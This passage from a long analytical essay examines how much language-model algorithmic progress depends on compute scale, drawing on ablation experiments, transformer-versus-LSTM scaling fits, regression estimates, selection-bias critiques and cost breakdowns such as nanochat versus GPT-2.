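The re-tests gave both methods the same training budget, so a larger budget can't explain why a claimed gain of 2x turns out to be 1.1x. Most of the difference came from tuning the old method, and finding a better learning rate for AdamW is itself algorithmic progress. The re-tests therefore mostly shift credit for algorithmic progress from the people who invent methods to the people who tune them.

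Tuning and checking whether a gain is real both use experiment compute. Xin needed 81 training runs to assess one small change in tiny models. Suppose a company tries 20 ideas in a small model and confirms the best five in a model ten times as large, with ten times as much data. Each confirmation takes 100 times as much compute as a first trial, so the five together take 25 times as much as all 20 trials. A researcher who thinks the first trials are reliable enough will see little need for the confirmations, and will underestimate how much a shortage of chips would slow the search for improvements.

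This error seems to matter more for forecasts than pride in a particular optimizer does, but the re-tests don't show how common it is. Small trials may also be enough if scaling rules like those of Qiu and colleagues work for other kinds of improvement and at much larger sizes.

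## Experiments that measure which algorithmic gains need scale

If an algorithmic improvement's compute-equivalent gain stays the same as models grow, one small experiment is enough to measure its value at every scale. If the gain changes, researchers have to train models of several sizes and extrapolate the trend to sizes they have not tried.

Gundlach and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt to sort past improvements in this way. An earlier statistical study had estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But the improvements that the team tested in small models gave less than a 10-fold gain overall. Other improvements, which the team assessed from the literature, added less than another factor of 10, leaving most of the estimated gain unexplained.

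### Taking improvements out one at a time

An ablation experiment replaces one part of a working model with an older version and measures how much worse the model gets. The team used a tiny transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They trained each variant on 20 tokens per parameter, tried at least three learning rates, and compared how much compute each variant needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached.

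| Newer part | What it replaced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, which tells the model the order of the words | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function that the network applies to its intermediate results | GeLU | 1.17 |
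| RMSNorm, a simpler way to normalise | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

If these gains were independent, they would multiply. The team tested this by building a "retro" transformer that combined four older parts. Multiplying the separate gains gave a prediction that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. From an LSTM to a modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times. This second prediction was about 50% too high on a logarithmic scale.

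Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might do worse there than it did in the Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who tested every part this way would conclude that each had contributed more than it did. Similarly, if every inventor removed their own improvement from an otherwise modern AI model and honestly reported the damage, their claims could add up to more progress than the field had made.

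The size of this effect is uncertain, though. The 1.33 comes from curves the team fitted to models of many sizes. When they compared individual training runs instead, the four newer parts gave a combined gain of 2.7, much closer to 3.55.

### The transformer's growing lead

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. A transformer uses attention, a calculation that lets each token draw directly on any earlier token, and it can process all the tokens in a training passage at once.

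To see whether the transformer's lead depends on scale, the team trained modern transformers, retro transformers and LSTMs at many sizes. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. The final experiments took only three days on eight graphics chips. For each design, the team took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute C and fitted the curve

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α).

The 1.9 is the team's estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent α measures how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

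The modern transformer's gain over the LSTM therefore grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the compute used to train the transformer. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the gain by about 2.4. Over the range the team could test, the gain rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. The modern transformer's gain over the retro transformer grows by only about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, so the team treats it as constant.

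### A mistake that became expensive

The other large scale-dependent improvement was a better way to divide a training budget between model size and text. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model only by giving it less text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on model size. With ten times the budget, a developer would use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. People call this change Chinchilla rebalancing, after the model Hoffmann's team trained to demonstrate it.

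Gundlach and colleagues used Hoffmann's published loss formula to calculate the gain, rather than training models. Their equation gives about 1.1 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 1.2 at 10²⁰, 3.4 at 10²² and 9.4 at 2 × 10²³. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the change as correcting a mistake, which seems fair because the change didn't introduce a new kind of model.

The mistake matters for the argument about small trials because later researchers traced it partly to the small models from which Kaplan's team had extrapolated. Following the wrong rule wasted almost nothing at 10¹⁸ FLOP, where a researcher could easily have checked it, but it wasted about nine tenths of the compute budget at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

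### Where the 3,360-fold gain comes from

In the latest version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to 2023 compute levels and account for a 3,360-fold gain. They attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers trained by Kaplan's rule, and a further factor of 3.7 to Chinchilla rebalancing.

| Change | Gain | Base-10 logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
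| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | About 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes multiply to about 1,300. They account for 88% of the 3,360 total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, and 39% on a linear scale.

"Everything else" consists mostly of a 1.33-fold gain from the newer transformer parts and a twofold gain, taken from the literature, from mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them, so they can have far more parameters than they use for any one token.

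An earlier version of the paper accounted for a 6,930-fold gain by 2023 and a 21,400-fold gain by 2025, and attributed 91% of the 2025 total to the same two changes. MIT FutureTech's short summary still gives the 91% figure. The total for 2023 has since halved, but the share has hardly changed, so the share deserves more confidence than the total.

### One switch that looks like years of progress

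Gundlach and colleagues also calculated how much growth in compute can look like algorithmic progress when the LSTM is the baseline. They imagined a series of models that all use the same methods while compute grows 4.2-fold a year. Measured against the LSTM, the models' algorithmic efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year.

Suppose a developer adopts the transformer when it is 100 times as efficient as the LSTM, and then invents nothing for five years.

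| Years after the switch | Training compute | Gain over the LSTM | Gain over the first year's transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 163 | 1 |
| 3 | 74 | 433 | 1 |
| 5 | 1,307 | 1,151 | 1 |

Both of the last two columns are correct. Efficiency would stop rising as soon as compute was frozen, but a forecaster who saw only the comparison with the LSTM might expect it to keep rising by 63% a year.

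### How far the evidence stretches

The largest transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, estimated at six FLOP per parameter per token. The team fitted its curves only to results above 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the fit covers about a 20-fold range of compute. In the trend the team uses for notable models, training compute in 2023 is about 10²² FLOP, some 50,000 times the largest experiment, and the very largest training runs use far more.

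Over such a distance, a small error in the exponents causes a large error in the total gain. When the team held the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP constant but made the difference between the transformer's and LSTM's exponents 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case.

A more serious concern is that the LSTM may have been capable of better results. The team started from a strong recipe published in 2017 that used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Removing dropout lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. According to the team's fitted curve for LSTMs, achieving that improvement through scale would take about eight times as much compute, which is roughly the transformer's entire advantage in the smallest models. The team tuned learning rates at many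 sizes, and a two-layer LSTM did worse than their one-layer version. But they say that better settings might shrink the gap or even change how it grows, and they found very little published work on how to scale up LSTMs.

Other evidence is mixed. A 2021 study of speech models also found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs. But a 2022 study found little difference in how quickly several designs improved with more data, though its only LSTM was combined with a transformer.

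By one calculation from the results in the original transformer paper, a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well at translation as a rival that took about 23 times as much compute. The earlier version of the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues implied a 91-fold lead over the LSTM at roughly that scale. This suggests that the extrapolated lead could be too large, though the comparison is loose because the rival wasn't a plain LSTM and the test measured translation quality instead of loss.

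The experiments also leave out much of what developers improved. They did not test better training data, which some papers claim has produced gains as large as 10-fold. This omission could be serious if data accounts for most of the improvement in software, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests. However, even if the entire unexplained factor between 3,360 and 22,000 came from improvements that work equally well at every scale, the two scale-dependent changes would still account for 72%. The experiments also did not cover post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or teaches it to reason. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as a 10-fold increase in training compute.

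### Improvements that help small models

In *LLM-e Guess* (later revised as *Rethinking LLM Advancement*), Foley, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked how far language models could improve without more compute. They sorted improvements into those that help at every scale and those that help mainly at large scale. From published results, they estimated gains of 20 to 50 times for the transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts, and classified both as compute-dependent. Layer normalisation and rotary encoding, which they classified as compute-independent, produced gains of only about 1.7 times each.

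They then trained two small versions of GPT-2 with different changes and counted how many steps each needed to match the baseline's loss.

| Change | Gain with about 50 million parameters | Gain with about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
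| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention does the same attention calculation but moves less data inside the chip, so it saves time without reducing FLOP. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes. Multi-query attention reduces the data a model stores while generating text, and sparse attention has each token use only some of the earlier ones.

The first three changes together gave a gain of about 3.5, so a developer limited to small models can still make progress. But the gain fell to 1.8 in a model only about twice the size, which is odd because these changes are supposed to help equally at every scale. The training runs may have been too short. They stopped after 50,000 steps, while the full-sized model needs about 600,000, and the larger model may have had more left to learn.

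The evidence for compute-dependence is weaker still. Multi-query and sparse attention look less harmful in the larger model, but judging by the reported gains, neither improves on the baseline there. Yet both reached a lower loss than the baseline in that model, which by the team's own definition should give a gain of at least 1, so either the reported losses or the reported gains must be wrong.

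### Large gains found in small runs

Henry Josephson, a member of the Chicago team, drew a stronger conclusion in an Epoch AI newsletter. He wrote that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, so it would be harder for AI systems to improve themselves quickly through software alone.

In the discussion that followed, the safety researcher who derived an elasticity of 0.43 from the AI 2027 numbers replied that this was false, because the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention all first appeared in papers whose final experiments used only about 10¹⁹ FLOP. He estimated that one modern AI chip can do that much computation in about an hour, and that today's largest training runs use about ten million times as much. He guessed that the inventors first noticed the improvements in runs 5 to 100 times smaller than those final experiments.

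He argued that an improvement can be worth more at large scale and still be easy to find at small scale, as long as careful small experiments can predict the large gain. For multi-query attention, a researcher could calculate how much memory a large model would save. He also pointed out that the experiments had measured its effect on training, although its purpose is to make finished models run more efficiently.

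The results of Gundlach and colleagues support him on the transformer. Anyone who compared it with an LSTM in 2017, using models with fewer than 30 million parameters, would have seen an 8- to 29-fold lead, and could have seen that the lead was growing. They would not have known whether it would eventually reach 500-fold or 30,000-fold, but they didn't need to know that to choose the transformer.

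The safety researcher acknowledged that large, single advances are probably the easiest to spot. He also thought it plausible that the methods companies now keep secret are harder to predict from small runs. Chinchilla rebalancing is an example of a smaller advance that researchers missed, because the first team to extrapolate from small models got the answer wrong.

People in the discussion also disagreed about how well extrapolation works. One said OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from runs with a thousandth of the compute. Another asked whether OpenAI had known how disappointing GPT-4.5 would be. A third had heard rumours that GPT-4.5 reached a good loss but performed badly on practical tasks. If so, OpenAI may still have predicted its loss accurately. It is also easier to predict how a familiar training recipe will perform at a larger scale than to predict how a new one will.

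In another forum discussion, someone who had never worked at a leading company guessed that developers usually test new methods with at least a hundredth of the final run's compute. A critic replied that if only experiments near the current frontier counted, most past algorithmic progress would be irrelevant to models trained with 100 times more compute than today's. That conclusion seems too pessimistic, since developers still use the transformer at more than a million times the compute of its first experiments. A company may reasonably want a large test before it risks an expensive training run, even when the small tests were accurate.

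### What remains when compute stops growing

Someone replying to the safety researcher accepted that people could find improvements in small runs, but argued that progress might still have relied on growing compute. If most breakthroughs are worth more at larger scales, their value has been increasing as training runs have grown. When compute stops growing, that increase stops too, and researchers need new discoveries to replace it. The safety researcher called this a good point.

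Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the size of the effect using the earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. Algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, doubling about every 7 months. If compute had stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. The exponents in the latest version of that paper give almost the same doubling times.

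Even the 13-month doubling time makes progress look too fast, because most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the transformer. Without that switch, mixture-of-experts and the newer transformer parts leave a gain of about 2.7-fold in eight years, a doubling time of more than five years. The true doubling time is probably much shorter, since this estimate leaves out better data and everything else that the experiments did not test. But a forecast for a world with fixed compute still depends heavily on whether researchers will find another advance as large as the transformer.

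The share of gains that depend on scale may also be higher than Gundlach and colleagues estimated. Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold gain from mixture-of-experts at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain grew with compute. Replacing the assumed 2-fold gain with the 7-fold one would raise the scale-dependent share from 88% to 97%. Forethought suspects that training models to reason by rewarding correct answers also depends on scale, because a model must sometimes answer correctly for this training to work. It found no study that measured how the gain from this training changes with compute.

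These findings could lead a forecaster to expect either slower or faster progress at fixed compute. Past progress would have been slower without growth in compute, so future progress at fixed compute may be slower. But larger computers may also make new improvements worth finding. A field whose compute stopped growing at 10³² FLOP might then have many more improvements left to find than one whose compute stopped at 10²⁷, and past progress would be a poor guide to how many.

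Forethought concludes that a cap on the size of training runs would hold back AI for longer than people had estimated, because less algorithmic progress would continue under it. Some proposals would instead let training runs grow while governments or companies slow down research on algorithms. Forethought expects this to work badly, because growing compute makes scale-dependent improvements easier to notice. Poor tuning can hide a 1.4-fold gain from a researcher, but at a large enough scale even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, which would be hard to miss.

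### Which kind of dependence the experiments support

The experiments give the most support to the claim that better algorithms deliver their full benefit only at large scale. For language models' pretraining loss, two changes whose value grew with compute account for most of the gains that anyone has traced to particular methods. This evidence comes mainly from one team and one comparison with an old design. The roughly 3.5-fold gain in a small model shows that some improvements don't need scale.

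These experiments don't establish that most improvement comes from more compute. In Forethought's calculation, training compute grew 200,000-fold, from 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the gain from better algorithms was 155-fold at the starting compute and 21,400-fold at the final compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute gets 55% of the credit if it increases first and 77% if the algorithms improve first, because each additional FLOP then contributes more. The extra factor of about 138 requires both, and no experiment can determine which should get the credit for it.

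The experiments provide the least evidence on whether finding better algorithms takes experiment compute. The history of the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention suggests that a successful trial can take little compute, but nobody counted the trials that failed. If researchers needed 10,000 trials of 10¹⁹ FLOP to find one such improvement, the search would take 10²³ FLOP, half as much as the 2 × 10²³ FLOP training run in Forethought's calculation. If a good researcher needed only ten trials, the search would take 10²⁰ FLOP. Both possibilities are consistent with everything these teams measured, so forecasters can't use the results to determine whether the compute elasticity is closer to 0.2 or 0.6.

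## Statistical estimates from the record of past models

Gundlach and colleagues retrained only small models. Researchers who want to cover large ones usually use published results. They record the release date, training compute and performance of as many models as they can, then fit a curve to estimate how much additional compute and data improve performance. If newer models do better than older ones with the same compute and data, they call the difference algorithmic progress.

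In these studies, algorithmic progress is whatever improvement the release date explains after accounting for compute and data. The estimate therefore includes the effects of anything else that changed over the years, such as better training text, more careful tuning, more researchers and more compute for experiments.

### From a fixed target to a fitted curve

Hernandez and Brown used a simpler method in 2020. They retrained 15 image-recognition models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months.

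The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the accuracy target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved in less than one month. An old method can reach an easy target with more compute, but it may never reach a hard one however much compute it uses, and then the whole gain is counted as algorithmic progress.

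Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a curve to about a hundred models. In their equation, effective compute grows with the logarithm of actual compute (coefficient 0.154) and with each passing year (coefficient 0.159). One year of progress was therefore equivalent to adding 0.159/0.154, or 1.03, to the natural logarithm of compute, which is the same as multiplying compute by 2.8. At that rate, effective compute doubles about every eight months. When they resampled their data many times, the average doubling time was nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 25 months.

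To divide the credit, they averaged each advance's contribution over every possible order of arrival, which gives what economists call a Shapley value. Order mattered in the invented chess-like scores earlier, where new computers added 10 points if they arrived before the new method and 95 if they arrived after it. Averaging gives the computers 52.5 of the 90 points. This is a fair way to divide a total, but it is a convention, and it doesn't show what would have happened without the computers.

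According to Epoch AI's summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's study, progress in image recognition was roughly 45% due to compute, 45% due to algorithms and 10% due to data. The share for algorithms ranged from 25% to 71%, depending on which two models they compared, and was higher in the early years. People on the forum were arguing about this study when one of them accused safety researchers of overrating compute.

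### The 22,000-fold estimate for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to 231 language models. They started from a formula in which loss falls as the number of parameters N and the amount of training text D increase, and let both become more effective with time t:

loss = A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. By these estimates, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). The data were too noisy to establish a or b separately.

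Ho and colleagues extended this trend over 2014 to 2023 to get the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach's team later tried to explain. Small changes in the halving time greatly change the result. Over nine years, halving every 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400-fold, while halving every 7.5 months gives about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that they had not observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, and they used a Shapley calculation to attribute 60–95% of the performance improvement to compute.

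Ho and colleagues also estimated that the transformer was worth a 6.6-fold increase in compute at 10²² FLOP, while Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 352-fold increase at about the same scale. These estimates conflict less than they appear to, because Ho and colleagues assumed that the transformer lowers loss by a fixed percentage. If its advantage grew with scale, their equation would count that growth as progress over time.

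Three alternative versions of the statistical model allowed the effect of scale to change, and they fitted almost as well as the preferred version. We therefore can't tell from the historical record whether researchers kept finding new methods or kept gaining more from a few old ones.

Estimation is difficult partly because compute grew over time. If every laboratory had used exactly four times as much compute each year, release date and compute would carry the same information, and no fitted curve could separate their effects. Laboratories differ enough in their compute use to allow an estimate, but not a precise one.

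### Higher estimates from newer models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by comparing models within three of Meta's Llama families. Meta used one recipe to train models of different sizes in each family, so differences in capability within a family should show what compute does when algorithms stay the same. Ho and his co-authors measured capability on a single scale, which they built from the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

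On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among the most capable models, the part that compute did not explain rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell to about a sixth of its previous level each year.

The best models' total capability rose by 0.55 a year, so better algorithms and data account for slightly more than half. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to compute growing 4.5-fold a year, which is close to the actual rate. But the Llama families gave estimates of about 5, 4 and 20, and the team didn't know why the newest family was so different. When the team estimated the effect of compute from all models, regardless of recipe, the result was also about 20.

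A still higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI fitted a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each level of capability with the least training compute. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level fell 16- to 60-fold a year.

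Trend lines fitted to so few models can give extreme estimates. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain a year, which is implausible. The MIRI analysis gives an overall guess of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

One commenter thought the estimate was too high because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and because test questions leak into the training text. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, agreed with the MIRI analysis that the older estimate of threefold a year was too low for this kind of progress.

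| Estimate | Models | Annual fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images, 2012 to 2022 | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Language, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Language, to 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Language, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's review in 2026 | All of the evidence on language | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

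The annual rates in the first two rows are converted from halving times. The ranges are not all of the same kind. Epoch AI's figure is its reviewer's best guess after allowing for post-training, and he wrote that it might change from day to day.

### Catching up is easier than leading

MIRI measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers need less compute to match a result that another developer has already achieved. Frontier progress is how much more the best developers get out of their compute when they achieve something no one has achieved before.

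Distillation is the clearest reason for the difference. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and a second company nearly matches it with a student trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The second company's catch-up gain is 33. But if it trained a student of the same teacher with 10²⁵ FLOP, it shouldn't expect the student to match a normal model trained with 33 times as much compute.

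If large training runs stopped, developers could still distil existing models, but they would eventually run out of better models to distil. Catch-up progress can therefore be very fast and still depend heavily on growing compute. The catch-up rate is appropriate for estimating how soon a small group could reproduce a dangerous capability, but it is too high for estimating how fast the best models would improve on a fixed budget.

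Distillation probably isn't the whole explanation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled and still estimates sixfold, and including them barely changes the estimate. But developers don't always disclose how they trained a model, so some distilled models may have remained in the sample.

### What an analyst can't see

All of these curves rest on the assumption that laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. In practice, some are well ahead of others, and each laboratory chooses how much compute and data to use partly based on how good its algorithms are. Whitfill (2025) showed in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can badly distort the estimates.

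Suppose two laboratories release models in the same year. The second has ten times as much data as the first and uses it twice as efficiently, so its model is as good as one the first laboratory could build with 20 times its own data. An analyst who doesn't know about the difference in efficiency will conclude that ten times as much data helps as much as 20 times really does. The next year, both laboratories have ten times as much data as before and use it twice as efficiently. The analyst's overestimate of the effect of data accounts for the whole improvement, so she reports no algorithmic progress.

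Now suppose that the laboratory with better algorithms uses a tenth as much data as its rival. The analyst will then underestimate how useful data is. If both laboratories again increase their data tenfold and double their efficiency, the analyst will report a 7.3-fold efficiency gain, although the true gain was twofold, as before.

Whitfill tested the effect with simulated losses, using the actual dates and amounts of data from Ho and colleagues and setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The standard method gave estimates of 16.5% when better algorithms coincided with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they coincided with less (a correlation of −0.5). He warned against taking the exact sizes of these errors too seriously, since they depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

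Companies with better algorithms could plausibly use either more data or less. A company with excellent engineers may be good at both algorithms and collecting data, while a company with a large lead in algorithms may see no need to pay for more data. Whitfill found a hint about the direction of this correlation in the exponent for data, which is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so their estimate of the rate could be nine times too high.

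Dividing the growth rate by nine would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold. That reduction is probably too large, because even the tiny models that Gundlach's team trained had a 7.9-fold gain. The exponents may also differ for other reasons, such as model size. But Anson Ho, who led the original study and wrote Epoch AI's review, called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

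### Recounting the improvements one by one

Another way to check an estimate of total algorithmic progress is to list the improvements that contributed to it. Steven Byrnes tried this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the forum post that discussed nanochat, in a revision from February 2026. He estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding gains from the transformer and its correct settings.

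His list allows a factor of 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for the other changes that Gundlach's team examined, and 2 for newer tricks. These multiply to 9. He put other improvements into separate categories:

- Methods that let models handle much longer texts matter a lot, but he didn't know how to quantify them.
- Hardware-specific optimisation makes a training program run well on particular chips. It can help greatly, but it has a ceiling, since a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time.
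- Better data includes expert-written examples and text generated by stronger models.
- Learning from human feedback, reasoning and working with images give models new abilities, which he thought a single efficiency number described poorly.

Better data is an especially large hidden part of what people call algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues said they couldn't separate gains from better text from gains from better use of the same text. Epoch AI's review cites the revenue of Surge AI, a training data supplier, as evidence that data accounts for most of the total. That revenue was more than $1 billion. The review also points out that progress of tenfold a year would imply a millionfold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and that their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

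Byrnes checked his account against nanochat. Training GPT-2 in 2019 took 32 of Google's chips 168 hours and, at $8 per chip-hour, cost about $43,000. Training nanochat to the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks cost $73. The cost fell by a factor of 589, which he rounded to 600 and broke down as follows.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
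| Cheaper computation | 6 | 28% |
| Core learning algorithm | 5 | 25% |
| Hardware-specific optimisation | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| Total | 600 | 100% |

The arithmetic is right, since 6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8 is 600. The factor of 6 also has some support, because the computation chips provide per dollar has grown about 30% a year, which compounds to a factor of 6.3 over seven years. But Byrnes chose the other three factors to fit. Factors of 10 for the learning algorithm and 4 for data, with the 2.5 unchanged, would also give 600. The example therefore shows only that his account is possible.

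Excluding the effect of cheaper computation leaves a 100-fold saving, or about 1.9-fold a year. An analyst who called all of that algorithmic progress would report a rate not far below Ho and colleagues' estimate. If Byrnes's split is right, the core learning algorithm improved by only about 1.26-fold a year.

### Amodei's fourfold guess

In 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that algorithmic progress was "maybe ~4x/year", and contrasted this with 1.68-fold a year from a paper his team had published in 2020. The 2020 figure is the rate implied by Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, which came from image recognition, so the comparison does not show that algorithmic progress in language models had sped up.

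Byrnes found Amodei's guess hard to believe. Fourfold gains every year for seven years would total more than 16,000-fold, and even allowing for slower progress at the start, he thought Amodei must mean at least 3,000-fold. Commenters replied that Amodei was describing the current rate. This objection matters more than Byrnes allowed, because if the annual rate had risen smoothly from 1.68 in 2020 to 4 in 2025, the total gain over those five years would be about 120-fold, compared with 1,024-fold at a constant 4.

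Byrnes's own explanation was that Amodei might be counting some improvements twice. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, but the share of their capacity in use falls from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Engineers then get it back to 60%, which an insider could reasonably call a 1.5-fold gain in training efficiency. The company's total computation has only doubled, but anyone who multiplies the twofold growth in compute by a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain will wrongly conclude that it has tripled.

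Amodei may well know of large improvements that Anthropic has never published. But gains measured separately can add up to more than their real combined effect, as they did in the ablation experiments by Gundlach's team.

### Objections to the recount

One critic listed more than a dozen methods in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach's team had not tested. A member of the team replied that their paper covered only the period to 2023, as did the study they were trying to explain. Byrnes had used the paper to draw conclusions about a longer period, so the criticism does apply to him. After hearing from commenters, he raised his estimate for the core algorithm from 3–5 to 10. Some of the critic's numbers seem high, though. He credited Muon with a twofold gain, while the re-tests mostly found gains of 1.1 to 1.4 times.

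The critic also thought Byrnes had originally allowed too much for hardware-specific optimisation. Published training runs used 30% of their chips' capacity in 2019 and between 38% and 55% from 2022 to 2025, which is consistent with engineers working hard just to keep larger clusters from becoming less efficient.

His third example was Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021. It matched the scores of two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute. At threefold a year, a tenfold gap is more than two years of progress, but here the older model was more efficient. Byrnes thought DeepMind's data could explain this, since Gopher's training text included about 20 times as many books. Whatever the reason, the gap shows that it is a poor assumption that laboratories are equally good at any given time.

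Other commenters objected that Ho and colleagues left out training for reasoning and training on human feedback. A small model with this training can do things that a much larger one without it can't, so one can express the benefit as a reduction in the compute needed, like the tenfold gain estimated for reasoning models. Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do should include this benefit, but an estimate of how much better the learning algorithm has become at predicting text can leave it out.

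The regressions also have a technical defence, because the data after 2018 contain many transformers of different sizes and dates. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the fitted curve should show no progress, even if the transformer's lead over the LSTM kept growing. This is right in principle, but the data may include too few old and new models of the same size to correct the curve. Ho's review accepts that scale-dependence could explain much of what his study measured.

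### Over-crediting algorithms without being biased

The threefold yearly improvement in algorithms that these studies report is probably too optimistic as a forecast for a period when compute has stopped growing. The analysts labelled whatever compute did not explain as algorithmic progress. Part of the threefold may therefore come from using the transformer in ever larger models, part from better data, and part from distilling models that someone else trained at great expense. Because of that label, even a researcher with no pride in her own ideas could expect too much from algorithms alone.

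Overestimating the contribution of algorithms is therefore not by itself evidence of attribution bias. A forecaster who corrected the published rate for statistical errors, then lowered it again to account for researchers' supposed vanity, might correct the same error twice. The statistical errors also don't all favour algorithms. If the best laboratories use the most data, Whitfill's argument implies that the standard method underestimates the contribution of algorithms.

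None of these regressions includes experiment compute, which has also grown nearly every year, so progress of threefold a year is equally consistent with a compute elasticity of 0.2 or 0.6.

Whitfill suggests two remedies. Researchers could assign compute or algorithms at random in experiments, or they could look for an event that changed how much compute laboratories had without changing the quality of their algorithms. A late delivery of chips might be such an event. The delay could also help show how much the search for new methods slows when laboratories have less compute, provided there are records of the trial runs before and after.

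## How developers spend, and what those with few chips achieve

How developers spend money is another check on what people say about compute. A company with a billion dollars for research can buy chips or hire people, and its choice is some evidence of which it expects to help more. Other companies, mostly in China, can't buy all the chips they want, so their results give a rough idea of what researchers can do with fewer.

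### Where research compute goes

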